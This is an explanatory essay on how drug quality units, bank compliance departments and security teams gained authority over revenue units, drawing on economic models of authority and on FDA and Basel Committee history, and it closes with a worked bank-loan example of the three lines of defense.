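# How compliance, information security and quality functions gained authority in other industries, and what AI companies can take from it

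## What risk functions do and why they clash with revenue units

Large companies have risk functions, departments whose task is to find, limit or stop harm. A drug manufacturer has a quality unit, a bank has a compliance department and a risk department under a chief risk officer (CRO), and most firms that hold other people's data have an information security team. Risk functions work beside revenue units, such as a trading desk, factory or product team, which managers judge by what they sell, make or ship. AI companies have both kinds of department too, and the people who test a model before its release may have to ask colleagues to hold back a product that is otherwise ready to sell. Older industries have dealt with such conflicts for much longer, and their risk functions have only sometimes gained authority over revenue units.

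Three ordinary decisions show what the work is like. In a drug factory, an analyst finds that tablets from a finished batch dissolve more slowly than the specification allows. The quality unit holds the batch while it looks for the cause, and the production manager misses the month's target. In a bank, a compliance officer cannot establish where a prospective client's money came from and refuses to open the account. The banker who spent six months courting the client loses the fees. In a software company, the chief information security officer (CISO) learns a week before a launch that a flaw in the new product would let outsiders read customer records. She asks for three weeks to fix it. The head of the product team has already paid for the advertising, and he offers instead to sign a risk acceptance, a written statement that the business will bear a known risk rather than fix it.

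These three people have unequal power. The batch cannot leave the warehouse until the quality unit approves it. The compliance officer can refuse the client, though the banker may appeal to someone above them both, while the CISO can only make requests.

Companies often divide responsibility for risk using the three lines of defense, a model best known from banking. Business units are the first line and own the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff are the second line and oversee the business units. Internal audit is the third line and checks both. A banker therefore remains answerable for a client he brings in, even after compliance has reviewed the file. The model does not settle who prevails when a business unit wants to go ahead and the risk staff object.

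### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The person with formal authority often lacks real authority because someone else is better informed.

Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as the head of a division. The company can carry out one of several projects, and at the start neither person knows what any of them will yield. Both can put effort into finding out. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommended. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favorite and she approves it, because she would do worse by guessing. So the agent gets his way with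 probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide. If an executive understands 30% of proposals and a division understands 90%, the executive controls 30% of the decisions and the division controls 63%. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough to propose anything.

How hard the principal investigates depends on the stakes and on how much she trusts the agent. Let *B* be the profit from her preferred project and α the share of it that she can expect when the agent chooses. She investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, so she does more when *B* is larger and less when the agent is trustworthy and well informed. She also investigates less when she is overloaded or in a hurry. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking takes away a week of sales, so she checks it briefly or not at all.

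A risk function can be in the principal's position. It may have a formal veto and still approve nearly everything, because it has forty proposals a week to review or because all it knows about a product comes from the team that built it. The revenue unit can also use timing to its advantage. Aghion and Tirole remark that an agent whose project the principal would dislike might gain by proposing it late, when she has less time to examine it, although the lateness could make her suspicious.

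A footnote in the paper adds a qualification that matters a good deal for risk functions. Approving a project without knowing what it is makes sense only if the agent's favorite cannot do the principal real damage. If one of the possible projects would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can still refuse to approve anything until the agent produces verifiable evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one. This is the best argument for giving a risk function a veto. With a veto, the quality unit can hold a batch until the factory shows that it is sound, without having to prove that it is bad.

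The model also supports an argument that revenue units can make against close supervision. An agent who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects, so the company loses some good ideas. He may also withhold information. In the model, he shares what he knows early only if β, the fraction of his best outcome that he would get from the principal's choice, is larger than *e*, his own chance of becoming informed. When the two sides want very different things, that condition fails and he keeps quiet. A veto can therefore leave its holder with less of the information needed to use it well.

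### A deal that pays the unit and costs the company

Much of the conflict between risk functions and revenue units comes from what gets recorded. Accountants book the fee from a deal when it closes, and everyone knows who brought it in, but the accounts don't show a loss that did not happen.

Suppose a deal earns 10 million but carries a 2% chance of losing 800 million. The expected loss from that risk is 16 million, so the company can expect to lose 6 million overall. The unit that proposes the deal receives 5% of the revenue and bears none of the loss. Its members have a 98% chance of collecting 500,000 and a 2% chance of forgoing the bonus and perhaps losing their jobs. For their incentives to match the shareholders', they would also have to bear 5% of the loss, or 40 million, which few trading desks could pay.

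Desks learn slowly from experience, because one that closes ten such deals a year has an 82% chance of getting through the year without a loss. A loss becomes more likely than not only at 35 deals, and by then the desk would have booked 350 million in revenue and, if it had avoided a loss, taken 17.5 million in bonuses.

The risk officer who refuses the deal has little to show for it. The deal would probably have gone well, and her colleagues see the 10 million that a competitor earned instead. In the two cases out of a hundred where it would have gone badly, she has saved the company 800 million without anyone ever knowing.

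The two sides can quarrel without anyone being dishonest. The deal breaks even on average at a 1.25% chance of loss. At 1% the company gains an average of 2 million, and at 2% it loses an average of 6 million. Ten deals in a row without a loss hardly help to show which figure is right, because that would happen 90% of the time at 1% and 82% of the time at 2%. The desk can sincerely believe the chance is 1%, and it will sometimes be right. A risk officer who turned down every deal with a large possible loss would also cost the company money.

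### What theory predicts about who wins

Sociologists looked for sources of power outside the organization chart. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), Crozier drew on his research at a French clerical agency and a French industrial monopoly to argue that power goes to those who control something unpredictable on which others depend. He did not expect formal rules to end this. An essay on Crozier in *La Vie des idées* explains that an organization's members rework whatever structure it adopts and try to turn it to their advantage.

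*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) shifted attention from the power of individuals to the power of departments, which it traced to the division of labor. A department is stronger the better it copes with uncertainty, the more central its work is to the rest of the organization, and the harder it is to replace. The support for this theory is moderate. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (Saunders, 1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, but university administration is quite different from trading. The theory still helps to explain why revenue units start with more power. A company depends every quarter on uncertain income, which the revenue units bring in. Risk functions also cope with uncertainty, but it concerns losses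 so rare that in most years most managers see no need for help with them. The need becomes obvious after a disaster or when a regulator threatens the company's license.

Some economists consider the opposition useful in itself. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two people with opposed goals can serve a decision maker better than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the reasoning and extend it. Suppose a company must expand a line of business, shrink it or leave it alone. It can see which decision is made but cannot verify how hard anyone searched for the facts, so it has to tie rewards to decisions. A single analyst who is rewarded when her findings lead to a change will stop searching once she has found a good reason to expand, because a good reason to shrink would cancel the first and leave her no better off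 than if she had found nothing. If the company rewards her for leaving the business alone, she can collect the reward without searching.

Using two advocates removes the difficulty. One gains only if the company expands and the other only if it shrinks, so each has a reason to search for evidence. Suppose a search costs *K* and produces evidence with probability *x*. An advocate wins when he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so the smallest reward that will get him to search is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)]. If *x* is one half, that reward is four times the cost of the search.

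In practice the two sides seldom search at the same time. The revenue unit proposes and the risk function then reviews, much as spending ministries in most European countries draw up their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues found that this order saves money, because the company can set the reviewer's reward after seeing what the first side has found. The drawback is a slower decision or, where time is short, a less thorough search. In their model, once the revenue unit has made a good case, the most a reviewer can achieve is to keep things as they are, so she will search only if the company rewards her for that outcome. Rewarding risk staff only for the deals they helped to close therefore discourages them from searching.

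The advocacy argument, which researchers have since tested on bank lending, also assumes a judge who wants the right answer. A division head whose bonus depends on revenue is poorly suited to that role. In a short 2009 paper, *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar left out the judge, gave the risk manager the final say and asked when the manager's independence would still fail.

In their model a trader picks one of two assets of equal value, one of them riskier. A public signal, right with probability μ, shows which of the two is likely to pay off. The risk manager then learns what the necessary capital costs, and approves or refuses. As in the deal above, the trader shares in gains and bears no losses, so she leans toward the riskier asset even when the signal favors the other. What restrains her is the prospect of a refusal. She follows the signal toward the safer asset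 when

μ*F*(μ*h*₂)*g*₂ > (1 − μ)*F*((1 − μ)*h*₁)*g*₁

where *g* is the trader's reward from a success, *h* is the risk manager's, *F*(*z*) is the probability that capital costs less than *z*, and the subscript 1 marks the riskier asset.

For example, if a signal is right 70% of the time, a trader whom nobody checks will follow it as long as success with the riskier asset pays her less than 2.3 times as much as success with the safer one. If the company adds a risk manager who earns the same from either asset, and the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the trader will follow the signal up to a ratio of 5.4. If the risk manager earns twice as much from the riskier asset, the limit drops to 2.7, and the company loses almost all the benefit of employing him.

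Tying traders' pay more closely to profits therefore weakens the check, as does giving the risk manager any share of the upside. Landier and colleagues add two more dangers. Riskier assets have a larger upside, which makes the trader care less about a refusal. Traders can also offer the risk manager favors, such as a lucrative job on the trading side, and the more a trader stands to gain relative to the risk manager, the more easily she can offer them.

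Independence fails in this model because the trader benefits from repeatedly proposing the risky asset, and some of the proposals get through. The model doesn't include a chief executive or anyone else who overrules the risk manager. The paper's only evidence of pressure from the top is a quote from a senior executive at a troubled bank, who called senior managers "addicted to the revenues and arrogant about the risks they were running." That is one person's account, and checking whether executives in fact sided with the profit earners would require the records of particular companies.

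The same paper contains a remedy that relies on the risk manager's power to refuse. The company can charge him more for capital when an asset goes against the available information. He then refuses such assets more often, the trader expects this, and in the model some surcharge is always high enough to make her follow the signal. In the deal above, a capital charge of 16 million would turn the 10 million of revenue into a loss of 6 million, and a risk manager accountable for that charge would refuse. The result depends on the risk estimate. If the desk persuades the company that the risk is 1%, the charge falls to 8 million, the deal shows a gain of 2 million, and he approves what may still be a bad deal. Landier and colleagues concede that the charge loses its effect when information is poor or when market prices understate the risk.

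Competition can undermine even a well-designed risk function. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race one another to trading opportunities. Managing risk costs more under time pressure, and the amount of time pressure depends on the firms' own choices about risk management. Each firm may then have good reason to abandon risk management, although the result is inefficient for the group. One firm's risk function cannot fix this, because its firm would lose trading opportunities to the others, but regulation that binds all the competitors could.

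### Nine tactics and two questions

Risk functions, and the lawmakers and regulators who back them, have used nine tactics to improve these odds. The right-hand column gives the reason to expect each tactic to have some effect, based on the theories above.

| Tactic | What it consists of | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Release authority | The power to stop a product, loan or system from going out until the function approves it | The revenue unit has to supply the proof |
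| Independent reporting line | A chain of managers outside the revenue unit who set the risk staff's pay, budget and careers | Revenue managers have fewer favors to offer and fewer punishments to threaten |
| Board access | The right to speak to the directors without going through the chief executive | Directors learn what they would otherwise approve unread |
| Personal accountability | A rule that makes a named individual answer, in law or under a regulator, for a decision or a duty | A manager bears some of the loss in person |
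| Pay linkage | Tying managers' pay to risk results, or keeping risk staff's pay independent of sales | The unit's gain moves closer to the company's, and the reviewer has no share in the upside |
| Outside enforcement | Inspection and punishment by a regulator, court or other body that the company does not control | Managers need help with a new uncertainty, and competitors face the same rule |
| Use of incidents | Obtaining staff, money or powers in the period after a visible failure | For a while, everyone can see the loss |
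| Toolmaking | Building reports, scores or models that managers come to rely on in their own decisions | The function becomes central and hard to replace |
| Embedded staff | Risk specialists who work inside a revenue unit and help with its daily tasks | The specialists learn of problems early |

Toolmaking and embedded staff need no formal authority. They build standing, which is how willingly others in the company heed a function. They can also work against other entries in the table. A security engineer who sits with a product team hears about a flaw months before the launch, but she also comes to depend on the goodwill of the people she is meant to check, which an independent reporting line is meant to prevent.

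Each tactic can be judged by whether it changed decisions and whether it reduced harm, but both are hard to establish. The obvious measure of a function's influence is how often it rejects a proposal, but Aghion and Tirole point out that this count misses the proposals people never make because they know they would be rejected. A compliance department that refuses no one may be powerless, or its bankers may have stopped bringing doubtful clients. Aghion and Tirole suggest other signs of influence, such as whom colleagues try to win over.

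Harm is even harder to measure, because large losses are rare and a few years without one are weak evidence of anything. Changing decisions also does not guarantee less harm. A client whom one bank refuses may open an account at another, and a risk function that blocks the 1% deals along with the 2% deals gives up 2 million, on average, for each 1% deal it blocks.

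## How drug quality units got the legal power to reject a batch

A drug factory's quality unit can hold a batch because US law requires the company to give it that power. Under section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, every manufacturer of finished drugs must have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and the drugs themselves. Few risk functions in any industry have such explicit authority over release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not issue the rule until 1978, almost forty years after the disaster that started the process.

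### From contaminated tablets to a rule

In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York began selling sulfathiazole tablets contaminated with phenobarbital, a powerful sedative. Doctors used sulfathiazole against pneumonia. *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, a compilation of press reports and later accounts, includes an estimate that tablets from one lot held an average of 350 mg of phenobarbital. A dose of 100 to 150 mg is enough to put a person to sleep. By late March 1941 hundreds of federal inspectors were searching for some 400,000 tablets, and by April 2 they and others had recovered 280,000. FDA's commissioner complained that Winthrop had not satisfactorily explained why it had not notified the agency immediately.

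The exact death toll is unknown. The American Medical Association's journal linked 17 deaths to the tablets in April 1941, and a later reference book gives at least 82. *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod, 2004), a history by an FDA historian, counts more than 300 people killed or injured. Winthrop pleaded guilty and was fined $15,800 (FDA, *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*), or about four cents per contaminated tablet.

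Winthrop already had a legal duty to control its production. In 1938, after an earlier mass poisoning, Congress had required makers of new drugs to use "adequate" methods, facilities and controls, but manufacturers had little guidance on what that meant. After the Winthrop case, FDA required detailed controls on sulfathiazole production industry-wide. It also began asking companies that applied to sell a new drug a set of questions about their manufacturing controls. In this early case, the regulator used an incident to gain powers, but no one inside the factory had gained any yet.

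In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug counted as adulterated if its maker had not followed current good manufacturing practice, whatever the drug contained. FDA published its first regulations on these practices in the Federal Register (1963). They had sections on buildings, equipment, personnel, records and laboratory controls, but none on a quality control unit. For critical steps such as weighing ingredients, they relied on one "competent, responsible individual" to do the work and a second to check it. That wording allowed the second person to be a colleague on the same shift who reported to the same production manager.

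Many companies struggled to comply even with these rules, and FDA officials disagreed about what to do. In interviews Junod draws on, one official, Al Barnard, recalled a colleague who wanted the agency to certify all drugs, as it already did antibiotics. Barnard preferred inspectors who stayed at a factory long enough to learn how it worked. FDA took his advice, and some inspections lasted nearly a year. Universal certification would have given the government a larger part in approving each drug for sale. Because FDA chose inspection instead, that decision stayed with the company, which then needed someone inside it to make the decision properly.

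The inspections were unpopular in places. Gerald Vince, who coordinated them, later thought FDA had spent too much time at companies whose work was acceptable. But Richard Williams, who left the agency for the drug company Richardson-Merrell in 1962, said he had wanted strict enforcement. His company was trying to comply and hoped its competitors would have to do the same, which fits Bouvard and Lee's case for rules that bind every competitor. Both men were recalling events from decades earlier, and Williams was speaking for a large company that could bear the cost.

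### What the 1978 rule settled and left open

FDA proposed a full revision in February 1976, received about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents, and published the final rule on September 29, 1978. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, which explains the rule, records a dispute about power inside companies. Several manufacturers objected that the new section on quality control interfered with management's right to organize the business. Another commenter worried that the draft would let management create a conflict of interest by putting the quality unit under the production department.

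FDA gave both sides much the same answer. Managers could arrange their departments as they wished, provided that an identifiable person or unit had final responsibility for the decisions listed in the rule. In a very small company, that could be one person. FDA also changed a definition in the draft so that the unit had to "be responsible for" quality control duties rather than "perform" them. Engineers and researchers could therefore keep doing the specialist work, and the quality unit had to make sure that they did it.

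The 1978 rule gave quality units formal authority but did not require an independent reporting line. A quality manager can reject a batch under section 211.22 and still have her salary set by an executive whose bonus depends on output. FDA maintained that the unit's authority would not be subordinate to anyone's, but it let companies create the kind of dependence that Landier and colleagues warn about.

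A newer rule for medical gases, such as hospital oxygen, goes somewhat further than the 1978 text. Section 213.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality unit*, repeats that text almost word for word, then adds that quality staff may do other jobs only if those jobs do not interfere with their quality duties or "subordinate the quality unit's responsibilities to any other unit." The addition protects the unit's responsibilities but does not specify who decides its head's pay or promotion.

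### One batch from ingredients to release

The remaining sections of Part 211 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, divide the quality unit's general power into a sequence of approvals. Suppose a factory plans a batch of blood-pressure tablets.

When the active ingredient arrives, it goes into quarantine. The factory takes samples and runs at least one test to confirm that the drum contains the ingredient named on its label. For purity and strength, the factory may rely on the supplier's report, as long as it checks the supplier's reliability at suitable intervals. Production may not use the material until the quality unit has released it, and when workers weigh it out by hand, a second person must confirm that it was released. If the material fails, the company must reject it. FDA explained in 1978 that the company can return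 rejected material to the supplier or use it for another suitable purpose instead of destroying it.

The production department may draft the instructions for making the tablets, and FDA accepted that it often has the greater expertise. But the quality unit must approve the instructions, and any changes to them, before they take effect. Operators can make minor adjustments to a machine without asking each time if the quality unit has already reviewed the procedure for such adjustments.

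Suppose a mixer breaks down halfway through a batch of tablets, and a production stage runs forty minutes over its time limit. This departure from the written instructions is called a deviation. The delay may be acceptable if it does not compromise the quality of the product, but production staff have to document and justify it. Leaving it out of the record because the tablets look fine would be a violation. The quality unit must also approve or reject the unfinished material during production, so it can stop the batch before the factory spends more money on it.

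Throughout the process, staff fill in a batch record. It lists the dates, machines, ingredient lots, weights and test results, and names the people who carried out and checked each significant step. Staff also use it to compare the quantity of tablets made with the quantity the ingredients should have yielded. If the difference falls outside preset limits, the company has to investigate, because missing or surplus material may come from a weighing mistake or a mix-up with another product.

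The finished tablets then wait in quarantine while the laboratory tests them. The laboratory must confirm the identity and strength of the active ingredient in every batch. Done properly, this check would have caught Winthrop's tablets. In this batch the ingredient is correct, but the tablets dissolve too slowly. The result is out of specification, meaning it falls outside the limits the company set in advance.

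The easiest way for production to avoid a rejection would be to retest the batch until it passed. If a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any single test, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal court limited this practice. The regulation requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification. Even if a later test passes, the company must investigate the earlier failures, include other batches and products that may share the fault, and record its conclusions.

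Suppose the investigators trace the slow dissolution to the mixer's breakdown. The quality unit must review all the production and control records before the batch can leave, and it must reject this batch because a drug that fails its specifications "shall be rejected." Production may argue that the investigation reached the wrong conclusion, but it may not ship the batch. It may also propose to reprocess the tablets, but it needs the quality unit's approval, and the reprocessed tablets must meet every standard that applied to the originals.

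The prohibition applies to everyone in the drug company, from production staff to the head of quality. The product manager in the software company could offer to sign a risk acceptance, but nobody in the drug company can do that for a failed batch. Even if a strong-willed chief executive wins over the head of quality, the company can't lawfully sell the tablets. The rule therefore partly compensates if a reviewer isn't firm enough.

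It also shifts the argument to decisions that still require judgment, such as whether a deviation mattered or whether a laboratory error explains a bad result. In Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Right Pieces for a Quality Program* (2019), the consultant Karen Ginsbury warned that executives can wrongly believe a product is fit for release because it meets all its specifications, despite serious deviations. Another consultant, Mary Oates, observed that companies can become more interested in releasing the product than in finishing the investigation. Someone who wants to release a doubtful batch has more to gain by influencing the investigation than by openly challenging the quality unit's right to reject it.

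A drug company that outsources work must still decide whether to sell the drugs. Some manufacturers asked FDA to let a contractor release drugs based on the contractor's own certificate of analysis. FDA refused because the contractor only performs a service and the decision belongs to the company that owns the drugs.

### A department or a named person

European law gives the decision to an individual, the Qualified Person. Directive 2001/83/EC, as quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology, makes this person responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with the law and with the marketing authorization, the official permission to sell the drug. The Qualified Person is therefore legally responsible for a batch that their own employer or client wants to sell.

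FDA considered a similar idea in 1978, when a commenter proposed that named people within each company certify product specifications and control procedures. FDA replied that the quality control unit already had these responsibilities and that management should decide how to assign them to individuals. An American company can therefore spread a release decision across a department, which lets several specialists examine it but may leave nobody feeling responsible for it. Oates, speaking of quality units in general, wanted them to have a single, final decision maker.

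Personal accountability makes a Qualified Person harder to persuade to release a questionable batch, because he would bear part of the loss if it caused harm. It may also make him too cautious. Releasing a bad batch could hurt him far more than releasing a good one would help him, so he has reason to hold some batches that are safe. Finding out whether European manufacturers reject more batches than American ones would require data on rejections, which companies rarely publish.

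In the United States, personal accountability comes from criminal law and can reach more senior people. Many manufacturers asked FDA to hold individuals liable only if a drug was contaminated or they had knowingly broken the law. FDA answered that Congress had deliberately required neither condition, citing the Supreme Court decisions *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). *Park* confirmed that a senior executive, in that case the president of a supermarket chain, can be held criminally responsible for violations he did not intend. The Qualified Person's duty applies to the person who approves the batch. The risk of prosecution under *Park* gives the executives above her a reason not to overrule her or deny her the staff to do the job.

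A less prominent provision in the Code of Federal Regulations supports this threat by requiring companies to have procedures for notifying their responsible officials in writing of recalls, FDA inspectors' findings and certain investigations, including those into complaints. An executive who receives these notices will find it hard to claim later that he didn't know of any problem.

### Why the power is enforceable

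Much of the quality unit's strength comes from outside the unit, and the specification matters most in daily disputes. In the tablet factory, managers and scientists agree on a dissolution limit before anyone knows which batch will fail it, and a laboratory can measure the result in a day. A trading desk and a risk officer, by contrast, can argue for years about the odds of a rare loss. But a dissolution limit that is too loose will let harmful tablets pass with complete paperwork.

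The power to reject is also easier to use and enforce because each batch has a number and sits in a warehouse, where the company can withhold it while selling others. Rejecting a batch costs the company the price of that batch, which hurts the month's figures but seldom threatens the business. People can also check whether the company obeyed by seeing whether the pallets are still in quarantine.

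Inspections make it risky for a plant manager to override a rejection. Companies must generally keep production records for at least a year after a batch expires and have them ready for inspectors. A manager who overrides a rejection must either leave evidence in those records or ask several people to falsify them, and any of those people may later talk.

Finally, the penalties block the sales that the revenue unit most wants to make. The law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, so the government can ask a court to seize the drug without proving that any of it is defective. Vince recalled helping to bring the first seizure on these grounds, and an appeals court decided the case in 1973. Arthur Beebe, an FDA regional director, told Junod's interviewer about another early case, in which a court barred a company from distributing more than 160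 drugs until it could show that it was making them properly. To a production manager, the expected profit from one doubtful batch looks small compared with the risk of being barred from selling the company's whole catalog.

FDA had strengthened its position further by making the 1978 rule binding. Manufacturers objected that fixed rules would freeze existing techniques and discourage better ones. The agency responded that it had mostly set objectives and left the methods to companies, and that anyone with a better method could petition for a change. FDA also said that with advisory rules, it would have to bring expert witnesses to every trial to establish what good practice was. Binding rules let it point to the text instead, which made violations easier to prosecute and the threat of prosecution more believable.

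### Signs that the power goes unused

Section 211.22 gives quality units the legal power to reject a batch, but a unit that signs off on every batch it receives has no real authority. The regulation doesn't show how often units use this power, or whether a quality manager at a particular plant, such as GlaxoSmithKline's in Cidra, Puerto Rico, could use it when production was behind schedule.

FDA sends warning letters to companies it finds in serious violation of its rules. Pharmaceutical Technology identified the lack of a properly functioning quality unit as a common theme in letters from 2019, citing four companies as examples. *Quality Unit Oversight Failures*, a blog post on more recent letters, describes a February 2025 letter to Linghai ZhanWang Biotechnology in China, whose quality unit could not ensure compliance with the manufacturing rules. At a company in India, inspectors found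 torn batch records and damaged laboratory printouts. At a Thai company that received a letter in 2024, production staff had altered master batch records and kept some production records in erasable marker on laminated sheets. A reviewer there might have had the authority to reject a batch, but could not rely on the records needed to make that decision.

The post also claims that production teams at some of these companies frequently overrode quality decisions. That would be the most direct evidence of a veto failing, but the post quotes nothing from the letters to support the claim, and it gives two different dates for one letter. Its quotations support only the weaker claim that some quality units had too few resources, weak procedures or poor information.

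Warning letters also come from a skewed sample. FDA sends them after inspections that went badly, so they reveal little about plants where a quality manager rejects a batch over production's objections and it never ships. They do show that FDA considers the legal grant of authority insufficient. According to the same post, FDA often orders companies to plan how they will give the quality unit the "authority and resources to effectively function," although the 1978 rule has required companies to give it the authority since March 1979.

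## How banks built compliance departments and the three lines of defense

Drug quality units got their power from a rule that lists the decisions they may make. Compliance officers in banks began as advisers, and over the following decades they gained mostly independence, in the form of their own department, a reporting line outside the revenue units and access to the directors. The main international text on their work does not give them the right to reject a product.

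### From a desk to a department

In American brokerage firms, compliance began as a desk where brokers could ask whether the rules allowed a sale or an advertisement. Branch managers, whose offices depended on commissions, remained in charge of the brokers. In 1964 Congress gave regulators the power to punish a firm for failing to supervise its brokers, but let the firm defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures and had followed them. Compliance staff therefore took on writing the procedures and keeping the proof, in addition to answering questions.

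Companies in every industry got a similar incentive in 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organizations took effect. A convicted company can get a lower fine under the guidelines if it had an effective program to prevent and detect crimes. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million fine, and a good program would halve the fine. The discount alone is then worth $500,000 a year on average, which is modest for a large bank, though the program is worth more if it prevents the crime. Because a judge examines the program only after something has gone wrong, the discount also gives companies a reason to build up records that will look impressive in court.

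The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of supervisors, gave banks a more detailed model in *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005). It defined compliance risk as the risk of penalties, serious losses or damage to reputation when a bank breaks laws, regulations or codes of conduct. The Committee made senior management responsible for managing that risk and asked each bank to set up a permanent, independent compliance function to help.

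Under the Committee's principles, a compliance officer who suspects that a lending team misleads its customers should be able to open the team's files and question its staff on her own initiative, and to bring in outside specialists. She would normally report to senior management but should be able to go directly to the board. The head of her department should not run a business line and, if he is not a senior manager, should report to one who does not run one either. If he leaves, the bank should tell both its board and its supervisor why, so a chief executive could still remove a troublesome head of compliance but would have to explain the decision to people he does not control.

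The Committee warned against tying compliance officers' pay to the results of the business line they watch, though it generally accepted tying it to the results of the whole bank. In Landier and colleagues' model, any share of the upside weakens a reviewer. A bank-wide bonus reduces that share because one loan product has little effect on a large bank's profits, but this reduction is lost when the bank earns most of its money from one line.

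The Committee did not require banks to separate compliance from the legal department, but it described how banks that had done so divided the work. The lawyers advised managers on the rules and drafted guidance for staff. Compliance officers monitored whether people followed the guidance and reported to management. The two jobs can conflict, because a lawyer may have to defend the company against an accusation that it broke a rule, while a compliance officer has to look for the breach and record it. Separate departments may also each leave a problem to the other, so the Committee wanted banks to allocate every responsibility clearly.

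The principles called for compliance staff to "assist" senior management, assess new products and sit on the new products committee if the bank had one, but did not give them the power to stop a launch.

### Where the three lines came from

Many banks adopted the three lines of defense while they were building compliance departments. Nobody knows who first applied the phrase to companies. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, noted suggestions that it came from the military or from sports. Her searches found the phrase in articles on parasitology, veterinary medicine and petroleum engineering. The compliance consultant Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, rejected the military and sports explanations but had no better one.

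The earliest mention of the three lines of defense that Zhivitskaya found in the public documents of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is from 2003, when the regulator observed that "a number of firms had adopted" the approach, with each line reporting to a different executive. Around that time, the FSA was studying how 22 UK financial firms managed operational risk (the risk of loss from faulty processes, people or systems), as Risk.net reported in *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA*. Some consultants later claimed that the FSA had required firms to adopt the model in 2003, but Zhivitskaya could not confirm this.

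The phrase "three lines of defense" took years to become common. The chairman of one risk committee told her he had hardly heard it before 2007 or 2008, despite more than a decade in banking. In 2010 the FSA said it had "long stressed" the importance of an independent risk oversight function, which it identified with the second line. But she found no earlier mention of risk oversight in its public documents.

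After the financial crisis, regulators promoted the three lines of defense model that firms had started. The Basel Committee included it in its 2011 principles on operational risk and its 2012 guidance on internal audit. The committee's later governance principles, reproduced by Better Regulation, call an independent compliance function "a key component of the bank's second line of defence."

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version of the model in 2013. According to Turner, the IIA wanted all three lines in every firm, whatever its size, and allowed firms to combine them only in exceptional circumstances. Auditors stood to gain from this, since the model gives them their own line. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams of the model by the four largest accounting firms and found that all gave internal audit a prominent place, which she thought unsurprising given that accounting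 firms drew them. In a survey by EY, one of those firms, 74% of insurers had formally adopted the model by 2015.

### One loan, three lines

Suppose a bank wants to offer shopkeepers a loan at 4% interest for the first six months and 14% after that. On a balance of 20,000, the monthly interest rises from about 67 to about 233. Some borrowers will be unable to pay, and some will complain that nobody told them about the second rate.

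The lending division is the first line. It designs the loan, chooses the borrowers, writes the sales script and answers for the losses and complaints. It should also check its own work, for instance by having supervisors listen to sales calls. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, which sets conditions for the lending and monitors it. Risk staff cap the total the bank may lend through these loans and question the division's estimate of how many borrowers will default. A compliance officer compares the script with the rules on fair selling and, after the launch, tests a sample of calls. Internal auditors, the third line, later check whether the supervisors listened to the calls and whether the compliance officer tested enough of them. They report to the directors.

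Suppose the compliance officer finds that 30 of the 200 calls in her sample never mentioned the second rate. The head of lending says compliance read the script before the launch, and she replies that his salespeople didn't follow it. Both have a point, but while they argue, nobody calls the customers back. The IIA itself warned in 2013 that risk and control groups could end up in an "ongoing debate about whose job it is" to do a task.

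Under the model, the head of lending owns the problem. A non-executive director whom Zhivitskaya interviewed objected that in practice the model can take responsibility away from the business, even though "ultimately it's the business that manages the risk." Many companies also have trouble identifying who is responsible for each risk. Turner cites a 2019 survey of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives by the magazine Compliance Week and Riskonnect, which sells risk management software. In the survey, 61% were only somewhat confident that their company could match each risk and control to a specific person or role, and 15% were not confident at all.

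HSBC tried to settle who was responsible by choosing the people who oversee a process, whichever division they work in, as Risk.net reported in *The three lines of defence*. In the loan example, one manager would answer for the whole sale, from the first advertisement to the signature. She would therefore be responsible for the call sample, even if the marketing department wrote the script.

People also disagree about whether the second line advises the business or approves its decisions. If the compliance officer can only advise, the head of lending can launch a product over her objections. If the bank needs her approval, she gains release authority, but he may consider himself no longer responsible once she signs. No laboratory test shows whether a borrower has understood a loan, so her approval depends more on judgment than a drug quality unit's does and is easier to dispute.

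A risk officer's judgment also depends on what the lending team tells her. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020), in *Blurred lines*, interviewed nine people in the first line and ten in the second at financial firms, and found that unequal knowledge between the two lines was part of what made it hard to keep risk work independent. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, unequal knowledge would weaken even an officer with a veto.

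Career prospects can make a risk manager even more cautious about refusing. Turner points out that second-line staff may see their next job in the business and hesitate to criticize managers who could offer it. In Landier and colleagues' model, a trader can offer a risk manager such a job as a favor. Refusing is also socially harder for someone who needs the lending team's cooperation every week. A Risk.net editorial, *The three lines of defence*, describes the first line as the source of a firm's "power and profits" and warns that risk managers who get too close to it can become pushovers, while those who stay too distant don't help solve the business's problems.

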